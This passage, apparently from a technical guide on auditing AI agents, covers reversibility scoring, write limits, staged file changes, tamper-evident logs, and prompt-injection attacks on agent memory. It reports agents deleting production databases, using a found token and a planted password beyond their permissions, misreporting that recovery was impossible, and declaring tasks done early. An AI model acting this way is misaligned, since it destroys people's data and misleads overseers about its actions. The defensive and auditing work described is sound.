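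The 51% match rate doesn't mean that half of the registry is wrong, because the sample included every tool labelled restorable or compensable, and those labels depend most on assumptions about who is watching and who can carry out the recovery. The registry labelled 31 tools restorable, but the reviewer gave that rating to only two tools in total. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the entries that a developer has marked as restorable.

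A tool's label can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that contains unsaved writing. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The inventory therefore needs an entry for each tool as the shop has set it up, and someone has to update that entry when the setup changes.

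The registry also leaves incidental notifications out of its ratings, which cover only how well someone can reverse the change itself. This is reasonable for sorting tools, but a developer who copies the labels into an inventory has to add the notifications separately.

### Scoring the route back

The registry gives each action a class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead give it a score between 0 and 1, and they calculate the score from a specific sequence of steps that might undo the action. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before the agent acts, POLAR searches these notes for a way back and scores every step in it:

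| How the step could be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It is reversible only under some condition, such as a time limit | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an external side effect | 0 |

Here w is the author's confidence in the note, up to 1. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step reduces it to 0. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. If the shop were 95% confident that it could cancel a courier booking, and put the loss from the fee at 0.1, the booking would score 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and go ahead. If the agent also had to send an email to complete the task, the sequence would score 0.

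An auditor can learn more from this than from a bare label, because they can inspect the proposed undo steps. But POLAR doesn't carry out those steps or simulate the state after the action, and Kang and colleagues say that the sequence doesn't prove recovery would succeed. The score also depends on the notes being complete. If their author records that a tool has an inverse but forgets to mention that it also notifies a supplier, POLAR may approve an action it should have blocked.

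The test results don't show much benefit from the scoring itself. Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but five of the six did worse on the retail tasks. POLAR often blocked retail returns and exchanges because the notes listed them as external side effects, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them.

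A further test with one model on the airline tasks suggests why blocking sometimes helped. Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline notes contained none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gain may therefore have come from stopping a weak agent from doing much. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so these results don't show whether POLAR makes an agent safer. It seems more useful for recording undo routes than for blocking changes.

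### Comparing the list with what happened

Tool declarations describe what should happen. To check them, the developer can run the agent in a test copy of the shop and record every database row that changes, every file it writes, every program it starts and every connection it opens to another computer. Anything recorded that has no entry in the inventory is a gap.

An agent's own account is not a reliable list of its effects. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. Some of the comparison agents declared a task finished before the application had saved the change, or altered neighbouring fields in a form while working on a new plan. The paper's own system uses a separate verifier, which checks fresh screens to confirm that the intended change has happened and that protected records haven't changed. The system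 fully met the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for the two comparison agents, but took more than twice as long. The verifier only checks fields that someone has specified and that appear on a screen, so it would miss an access key created in the background.

The recordings also cover only the shop's own systems, so they can show that data went to the courier but not what the courier's software did with it. Chan and colleagues give the example of one agent passing infectious code or instructions to another. The company that runs the first agent wouldn't see what the second one then did.

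The best evidence of effects beyond that boundary is usually the other party's records. The bank has records of the refunds it paid, the mail provider has records of the messages it delivered, and a cloud provider can list the access keys that still work. These records matter most when the shop doesn't know whether an action succeeded. If the agent requests a refund and gets an error message, the bank may have rejected the request, or it may have paid the money and lost the connection before it could reply. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error alone doesn't prove that nothing happened, and that a local copy of the request can't replace a missing record at the receiving end. *Agent libOS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of existing systems, none of which can guarantee anything about external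 effects from a local log alone. The inventory should mark such a refund as "unknown" until somebody has checked with the bank, because staff who guess that it failed may pay the customer twice.

### Estimating what the list misses

With two independent lists of an agent's effects, we can estimate how many effects are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are already marked.

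Suppose that over a few days the shop's log contains 180 external effects. The bank and the mail provider supply their own records of 60 effects from the same days, chosen at random, and 54 of those also appear in the log. The log therefore caught 54 out of 60, or 90%, of the effects in the second list. If it caught 90% of all effects, then the 180 it contains are 90% of the total:

estimated total = 180 × 60 ÷ 54 = 200

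So the log is missing about 20 effects. The shop has found six of them in the counterparties' records, and the other 14 or so are on neither list. The estimate is rough because the shop had only 60 records to compare. Allowing for chance alone, the true total number of effects could be from about 190 to 225.

Matching errors would push the estimate up. If the bank records times in a different time zone and staff fail to match six refunds that are in both lists, the overlap falls to 48 and the estimate rises to 225. This error is fairly harmless because people will look for effects that don't exist and will probably find the mismatch.

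Shared blind spots are worse because they make the estimate too low and leave no sign that anything is wrong. The calculation assumes that an effect missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second, but some effects are hard for everyone to see. Suppose the agent also made 50 copies of customer data in shared spreadsheets, which neither the log nor the counterparties record. The two lists would still contain 180 and 60 effects with 54 in common, so the estimate would still be 200. The true total would be 250, so the log would contain 72% of the effects instead of 90%.

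The same problem can occur within a single kind of effect. The shop's log and the bank's records might both list large refunds reliably but omit small adjustments. The overlap then looks reassuringly high because both lists contain the easy cases.

The shop can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of effect, since a log that catches nearly every refund may catch very few access keys. For kinds that no counterparty records, it should report that it has no estimate. It should choose a second source likely to fail for different reasons than the first. Two logs from the same computer may both stop when it crashes, while the bank's records continue. Two AI reviewers can also have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues ran their agent and their verifier on the same model, and they acknowledge that separating them doesn't rule out both making the same mistake.

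## Limiting what the agent can change or delete

A developer can't be sure of finding every effect an agent has, so it also helps to limit where unlisted effects could occur. Developers usually do this by restricting write access, which is permission to create, change or delete something. If the shop's agent has no write access to the payroll system, staff don't have to look for its mistakes there, unless another program passes them on.

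### Why write limits count as evidence

A write limit caps the number of edits staff may have to undo. The shop's agent makes about 100 edits a day, and staff may take three days to notice that something is wrong. A faulty agent could damage the whole order history in that time if it were allowed to edit any order at any speed. If the database accepts at most 150 of its edits a day, and each edit can change only one order, staff will have at most 450 edits to check. The agent is just as likely to make mistakes, but the shop can now rehearse repairing 450 edits and time how long it takes.

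Write limits also protect what staff need for recovery: the backups, the log of the agent's actions, and the passwords and keys for loading a backup. All of these should be off-agent, meaning that the agent has no permission to change the storage that holds them or the account that controls them.

Permissions that stop the agent from deleting backups are much stronger evidence than an instruction such as "never delete backups", because they apply whatever the model decides to do. Anyone with the agent's login can also test them.

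### Three deleted databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares three incidents in which an agent deleted a company's live database. In each case, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach.

The first incident happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service that lets people build software by chatting with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze and given it eleven warnings in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent could do this because Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production.

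No backups were lost, but the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback feature restored the data, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The survival of the backups doesn't prove that the agent lacked permission to delete them, so an auditor would have to test that separately.

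The second incident happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. While the agent was cleaning these up, he gave it an archive containing the old state file. The agent loaded the file, which listed the live systems, and ran the command to destroy everything on the list.

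The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the servers and network around it. It also deleted the automatic snapshots. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hosting company, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev hadn't known this snapshot existed, so he couldn't have used it to support a reversibility claim beforehand.

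PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. A single request, which took nine seconds, removed the live database.

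The ordinary backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy. He spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site and used them to recover the database, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

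Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control of the account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS believed that its token could only manage web addresses, and a harmless test would have shown that it could do more.

All three companies got their data back, but two of them depended on a copy that they hadn't arranged and couldn't load themselves. Other customers were told that their deletions weren't covered. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway user deleted the wrong volume through the same programming interface (API). A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. After the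 PocketOS recovery, another user asked for the same help in docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. This user had erased the data with a command inside the database, which left the volume intact. A reply explained that Railway's safeguard covered deleted volumes but not commands of that kind. The disaster backups therefore covered less than the user had assumed.

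Three published stories can't show how often agents destroy data or how often that data is recovered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures and weaknesses. In 92 of them, the agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating these counts as failure rates, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many agents ran without trouble.

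### What file permissions leave open

A developer might respond to these incidents by marking important files as read-only. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for an agent's memory, instructions and settings, which they call its self-state. These files are hard to protect because the agent needs to update some of them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that follows them may use its legitimate permissions to write a false memory, which then affects what it does in later sessions.

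Chen and colleagues logged in as the agent on a Linux computer and tried to change its main memory file in six ways: overwriting it, adding text to the end, cutting it short, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it. They repeated all six attempts under five kinds of protection.

| Protection | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
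| Read-only file owned by the agent | Overwriting, adding, cutting short | Replacing, deleting, switching permission back on |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwriting, adding, cutting short, switching permission back on | Replacing, deleting |
| "Immutable" flag on the file | All six | None |
| AppArmor, which restricts what a program may do | All six | None |
| Landlock, which restricts which files a program may reach | All six | None |

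The read-only settings didn't prevent replacement or deletion because Linux treats both as changes to the folder that lists the file, so it checks the folder's permissions instead of the file's. An auditor who tried only to edit the administrator's read-only file would have seen an error and wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't destroy it.

The three stronger protections also rejected an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same login, affected the same file and used the same operation as the attack. None of the five protections both stopped every attempt and let the agent keep its memory up to date.

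Chen and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could allow the writes and pick out the malicious ones. They ran nine detection methods on 55 attacks and 60 normal sessions. In 35 of the attacks, planted text led the model to make the change. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly, using the agent's permissions. A tool that compares files before and after each session flagged 52 of the 55 attacks, but it also flagged all 32 normal sessions in which the agent had updated its own state. A method that looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system flagged every attack, but also 58 of the 60 normal sessions. The two most selective methods raised three false alarms each, but they could judge only 23 of the attacks; one caught 15 of those and the other caught 13.

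The computer's records were more useful for tracing changes to their source. In a separate comparison of 21 attacks with 21 matching clean runs, they showed which file had changed and which process was responsible every time. Staff could use such records to find what needs repair, but they would still have to decide which changes were wrong.

### Backups under a separate identity

If a developer can't block all bad writes or reliably detect them, recovery depends on having an undamaged copy. Chen and colleagues stored backups of the agent's state in two ways, under the agent's own user account and under a separate, protected account. They then damaged the state and tried to restore it.

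| Where the backup was | Attack damages the state | Attack also destroys reachable backups |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Restored exactly | Backup gone, restore failed |
| Separate account | Restored exactly | Restored exactly |

The separate account also allowed exact restoration after eight further attacks on different parts of the state. The left-hand results are identical, so testing recovery only after ordinary damage doesn't show a developer whether a backup would survive the agent. To show that, the test has to include an attempt to destroy the backup.

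The agents had enough access to delete DataTalks.Club's snapshots and make PocketOS's ordinary backups unavailable, but the hosting companies' own copies survived. Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production in a new project. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

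A separate account helps only if the agent can't log in to it. Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't control the backup system, but a developer has to show this. If the shop keeps the backup account's password in a settings file that the agent can read, the agent can reach the backups.

Restoring a safe copy can also erase good work. In each of the tests in the table, a successful restore removed one legitimate update that the researchers had added after the backup. To estimate the loss in practice, they examined 236 normal sessions. The agent changed an average of 0.15 parts of its state in a coding session and 2.09 in a session about operating computer systems, so the amount of work a restore would erase depends heavily on the job. The researchers also knew which copy was clean, whereas staff investigating a false memory of unknown age would have to work that out first.

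These results come from one simplified agent program on Linux, and the blocking tests covered a single file. The numbers may not carry over to other systems, but the result about separate accounts probably will, since it follows from who has permission to delete what.

### Holding changes until a person commits them

A developer can also let the agent work freely on provisional copies and delay the real changes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built such a system after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm caused by an agent, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

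Among the cases of harm and demonstrated attacks where recoverability was known, 40% were not fully recoverable: 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Some of the losses involved leaked passwords or keys. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed quickly, so 40% is likely too high for agent errors in general. It is still a reason to doubt a developer's assumption that file damage is always easy to undo.

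Many of the reports also describe limits that blocked one way of changing or deleting files but not another. In 77 of them, restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to commands it ran directly, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with its own tool could use the computer's delete command instead. Filters that search commands for dangerous words were a factor in 52 reports. These filters are unreliable because there are many ways to delete a file, and a harmless-looking command can run a script that deletes everything.

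Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, controls changes to files instead of trying to interpret commands. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged, records the change separately and shows the agent the result. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed, and it can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit changes itself. To protect secrets, YoloFS also asks for permission before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't approved.

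Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example treating the deletion of a source folder as part of publishing the software. The original files were intact in all 11 because nobody had committed the changes.

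The eight self-corrections are encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be easier to miss in a long list. The other three cases depend on the user. The experiments used software to simulate the user, so they don't show whether a tired person would notice a missing folder before pressing "commit".

YoloFS didn't make Claude Code less capable on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or searching. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed every task and also needed 0.4 interventions per task, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that it keeps changes reversible.

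Until the user commits, staging lets them undo a change to a file by discarding the provisional copy, so the reversibility claim doesn't depend on a backup. Committing ends this option because YoloFS then replaces or deletes the real files, so a developer would still need backups for mistakes that people discover later. YoloFS also covers only files, so the shop would need other controls for its agent's refunds and emails.

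### Testing the limits

The subclaim "no login available to the agent can delete a backup" must cover logins the agent could find as well as those it was given, because its effective permissions, meaning everything it could do by any route, may exceed its official ones. At PocketOS, they included the permissions of a token in a forgotten file. A tester should therefore search every place the agent can read for passwords, keys and tokens, and find out what each one allows. The search should include the database, since some agents in Kaya and colleagues' tests found a planted administrator password there and used it after a request under their own login was refused.

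The shop can then attempt forbidden writes without risking its real data:

1. An administrator makes a decoy backup with the same settings as the real ones.
2. A tester uses the agent's login, on the machine where the agent runs, and tries to delete, overwrite and replace the decoy.
3. The tester repeats the attempts with every other credential from the search, and through every route, including the website, the command line and the API.
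4. The administrator checks from a separate account that the decoy is still there and unchanged.
5. The administrator deletes the decoy with a login that should have permission.

The third step would have exposed the gap at Railway, where the website delayed deletions for 48 hours but the API carried them out at once. The fourth step guards against misleading error messages, and Chen and colleagues likewise judged each attempt by the state of the file afterwards. The fifth step checks the test. If the administrator can't delete the decoy with the same command either, the earlier failures may have come from a typing mistake or a broken connection.

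The more closely the decoy resembles the real backups, the more informative the test is. If the decoy had stricter permissions, the test would pass while the real backups remained exposed, so the tester should compare both sets of permissions. The shop should also repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or credential.

Some protections allow deletion but delay it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API and to backups, according to Abdelwahab. This helps if people notice at once, as Crane did. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the delay will have expired on Sunday evening. The delay has to be at least as long as staff need to notice the problem and start recovery. The shop needs three days to notice and perhaps one more to find the right copy, so its delay has to be at least four days.

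A delay is also weak if the agent can cancel it. Grigorev switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that someone can remove it from the command line. If an agent has permission to change that setting, the protection only adds a step to the deletion. A retention lock is stricter because no login in the customer's account can delete the copy or shorten the retention period before a fixed date. A tester can check that the lock is real by putting a short one on a decoy backup, then trying to delete the decoy, shorten its retention period, and switch the lock off. They should try all three with the agent's login and again with the most powerful login the shop has. If any attempt succeeds with the most powerful login, the backup is safe from the agent only while the agent doesn't have that login.

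Other settings can shorten the recovery window indirectly. According to its *Data recovery* page, Replit offers 28 days of history for production databases on its more expensive plans and seven days on a cheaper one, and moving to the cheaper plan cuts the window to seven. After that change, staff could no longer recover from an error they discover ten days after it happened. The list of people and programs that can damage recovery therefore includes any that can change the subscription.

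Locking a copy preserves any wrong values in it, so the shop also needs locked copies from before the error. This is another reason to keep copies for longer than staff take to notice a mistake.

### What the limits cost

The shop's agent never needs to delete a backup, read the backup account's password or change how long backups are kept, so a developer could remove those permissions without stopping any of its work and has little excuse for not doing so. Restricting the data the agent works on is harder, because a wrong edit and a correct one need the same permission. Removing the right to delete whole tables helps only partly. An agent that can still edit orders could blank every address, and most of the restricted logins that Kaya and colleagues tested still allowed individual rows to be deleted.

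Users may turn off limits that block too much legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files, blocking software tests and builds. Some products then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and users who see that offer repeatedly may switch the protection off altogether. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Automatic approval of the agent's actions was a contributing factor in 80 of the 290 reports. An auditor should therefore check a setting's history as well as its current value, because staff may regularly suspend a limit to finish a job.

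Grigorev chose the strictest option after losing his database. His agent can no longer run Terraform commands, so he reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. That is reasonable for someone who changes infrastructure occasionally. In the shop, the same rule would require 1,000 manual actions a week, which would leave little point in having the agent.

Chen and colleagues suggest routing sensitive updates through a separate program called a trusted update broker. The agent would propose a change, and the broker would decide whether to make it, using its own login. The shop could use one to allow changes to a delivery address before dispatch and refuse changes to an order's price. The broker would need its own tests, because an agent that can get any change approved has as much power as it would without the broker. Chen and colleagues propose this as a direction for design and didn't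 test it.

Before adopting a proposed limit, the shop can measure how much correct work it would block. It could replay last week's 700 edits in a test copy under the restricted login and count how many are blocked. If these included 35 edits that staff consider correct, people would have to make about 35 edits a week by hand, or the shop would have to widen the permission and include the extra exposure in its safety case.

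## Keeping audit logs out of the agent's reach

A cap on the agent's edits limits how many records staff may have to repair, but staff still need an audit log, a dated list of the agent's actions, to find out which ones. The log should be kept out of the agent's reach for the same reason as the backups. If the agent can change the log, staff may repair the wrong records and believe they have finished.

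### What a log adds to recovery

Suppose staff at the shop discover on Friday that the agent has been putting wrong postcodes on orders since Tuesday. With a trustworthy log, they need to check only the 300 or so orders that the agent edited in that time. The log also gives the time of the first bad edit, say Tuesday at 14:10, so they know that Monday night's backup is the last clean one. Months later, an auditor can use the same log to check the shop's claim that staff corrected every order within four hours of noticing.

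The shop needs both a log of the agent's actions and the saved data for reversing them, and an auditor should ask about each separately. The log entry "agent changed the postcode on order 5512" identifies a problem but doesn't contain the old postcode. That is in the backup, which doesn't show who made the change.

Many secure logs store only a hash of each action's details, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash, so staff can use the hash of an old record to confirm that they have restored it correctly, but they can't recover the record from the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that keeps the details in a separate encrypted store. It warns that if the operator loses that store and has no copy, the hashes prove only that a log existed.

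Their system records eight things about each action. The example is an invented refund to the wrong customer.

| Field | What the entry might contain |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposed refunding £40 to customer 812 |
| Policy evaluation | Version 6 of the refund rules allowed it |
| Human approval | Nobody approved it, because it was under £50 |
| Execution | The exact request that went to the bank |
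| Effects | The bank's reply, with a transaction number |
| Context | The messages and order pages the agent had read |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its refund tool |
| Delegation | Which other agent, if any, asked for the refund |

Staff trying to recover the money mainly need the execution and effects fields. The context field helps them find other refunds that relied on the same misleading page. The effects field can also store the difference between a record's old and new states, which gives staff the data to undo an edit.

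### Who writes the record

Most agents' logs come from the harness, the program that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that programs could add to but not change, but the harness wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

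Harnesses can also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs omitted replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls presumably changed nothing, so staff would have had nothing to undo. But the logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

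One alternative is to log requests at a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. Only the gateway has logins for the bank and the database, so the agent has to send every request through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent and logs every decision about a tool call. Ideally, a gateway writes one entry before it forwards a request and another when the reply arrives. If it crashes in between, staff will find a refund request with no recorded result and know to ask the bank about it.

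Developers can also record the agent's actions in the operating system, which catches commands that bypass the gateway. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system, to monitor both the agent's network traffic and its requests to the operating system. *Agent-Warden* (2026) handles the harder case where an agent saves a script and an unrelated program runs it later. It tracks files as well as running programs, so the script's changes stay linked to the agent that wrote it.

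Gateway logs and operating system logs work well together. A gateway can log "refund £40 to customer 812", while the operating system may record only that some program connected to the bank. But if the operating system records a connection with no matching gateway entry, the agent has probably bypassed the gateway.

### Linking entries with hashes

Even if the agent can't reach the log, an administrator or an intruder might. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect that somebody has altered or removed entries. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

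h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value.

Suppose a log has eight entries, and someone changes entry 3 from a £40 refund to a £4 refund. This changes the correct value of h₃ and, because each hash depends on the previous one, the correct value of every later hash. If the forger changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at h₃. To hide the change, the forger has to replace all six hashes from h₃ to h₈, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A plain hash chain therefore gives little protection unless someone else has a copy of h₈.

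Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If the forger deletes entries 7 and 8, the remaining six form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design DNA, explains that a verifier can detect this only with the latest hash and entry count from an independent source.

A secret key makes forgery harder, because nobody can calculate a valid hash without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five methods of tampering with short keyed logs, in which the checks detected all 500 attempts. This mostly confirms that the code works, since the mathematics already rules out forgery without the key. None of the five methods removed entries from the end of the log. For that case, *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a verifier can detect the loss of entries up to the last saved checkpoint, but that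 entries added after it can disappear unnoticed.

The program that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that machine can steal it. Changing the key after every entry limits the damage. The program calculates each new key by hashing the old one, K_{i+1} = H(K_i), and then erases the old one. The auditor keeps K₁ in a safe place and can calculate every later key from it. An intruder who arrives at entry 6 finds K₆ and can forge entries from there on, but can't reverse the hash function to get K₃, so entry 3 is safe from forgery. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper by Schneier and Kelsey, note that this protection is limited because no one can trust new entries once an intruder fully controls the machine.

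### Proving one entry at a time

Checking a hash chain means recalculating a long run of entries, which is slow for a large log and may expose other customers' data. A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single entry instead. In a tree for eight entries, the bottom row has one hash per entry, A₁ to A₈. The next row has four hashes, B₁₂, B₃₄, B₅₆ and B₇₈, each calculated from a pair below. The third row has two, C₁₋₄ and C₅₋₈, which combine into a single hash at the top, called the root.

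To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: A₄, B₁₂ and C₅₋₈. The auditor already has the root and does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get A₃.
2. Combine A₃ with A₄ to get B₃₄.
3. Combine B₁₂ with B₃₄ to get C₁₋₄.
4. Combine C₁₋₄ with C₅₋₈ and compare the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so eight entries need three hashes (2³ = 8) and a million need about 20 (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If somebody changes entry 3, then A₃, B₃₄, C₁₋₄ and the root all change while the other 11 hashes stay the same, so the auditor's calculation no longer gives the root they were holding.

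A consistency proof shows that the shop has only added to the log since an earlier check. Suppose the log had four entries in the morning, so its root was C₁₋₄, and has eight by evening. The shop supplies C₅₋₈. If the auditor combines it with the morning's root and gets the evening's root, the first four entries haven't changed.

Agent Flight Recorder uses both structures. It builds a tree for each batch of 100 entries and links the roots in a chain, R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where M_t is the root of batch t. A missing batch therefore leaves a visible break in the chain.

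### Giving the latest hash to an outside witness

The shop could still rebuild its entire log, since it controls the entries, the software and any keys on its machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log under the operator's control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. The solution is to send the latest hash regularly to a witness, an outsider who stores it with the time it arrived. The witness needs no access to the log's contents. If the shop later rebuilds the log, the new hashes won't match the ones the witness has.

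Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With an outside record of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
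| Create a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The trees caught these changes only because the tamperer didn't alter the stored tree hashes. If the tamperer had recalculated those too, detecting the change would have required an outside record. The bottom row matters most in a dispute. The shop could show one version of its log to its auditor and another to its bank, and both would pass every internal check.

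A dishonest log operator can also give different hashes to different witnesses. *NovaFabric* (2026) therefore has a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. This defence comes from research on the public logs that browsers use to check website certificates.

Agent Flight Recorder publishes its root hashes on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They think that a blockchain is worthwhile when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone they both trust, but that write-once storage is enough for internal audits. For an organisation with a single auditor, emailing the hash to the auditor would probably be enough.

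How often the shop publishes its log hashes matters more than where it publishes them, because an intruder can rewrite any entries the witness hasn't covered yet. Publishing after every 100 actions would leave a gap of 100 seconds for an agent that takes one action a second, but about 100 minutes for the shop's agent, which takes about one a minute. The shop should publish on a timer instead, and the witness should raise an alarm if a hash doesn't arrive on time, since an operator who wants to rewrite entries could delay publishing.

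An auditor can test this protection by deleting one entry from a copy of the log, recalculating every hash and signature with the keys the shop holds, and giving the result to whoever normally verifies the log. If that person accepts it, they aren't comparing it with the witness's record.

### Actions that never reach the log

A perfect hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them, but not that the program wrote an entry for every action. Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes proving this completeness from its goals.

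Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't reveal actions that an agent leaves out of its log. For example, an agent might send two emails in a week, both with permission. It might instead send those two and a third without permission, and leave the third out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can tell whether the agent had permission for every email it sent. Signatures don't help, because leaving out the third email doesn't change any signed entry.

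The proof also shows that refuting a claim about a log is easier than supporting it. A single confirmed email sent without permission refutes the claim, provided the record of permissions is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs a second record, outside the control of the agent and its developers, that would have caught any violation.

For emails and refunds, the mail provider's and the bank's records can serve, and the auditor should compare them with the log in both directions. A refund that appears only in the bank's record was omitted from the log. One that appears only in the log may have failed, may still be in progress, or may never have existed. The comparison also supplies the data for the earlier estimate of how many effects are missing from both the log and the outside record.

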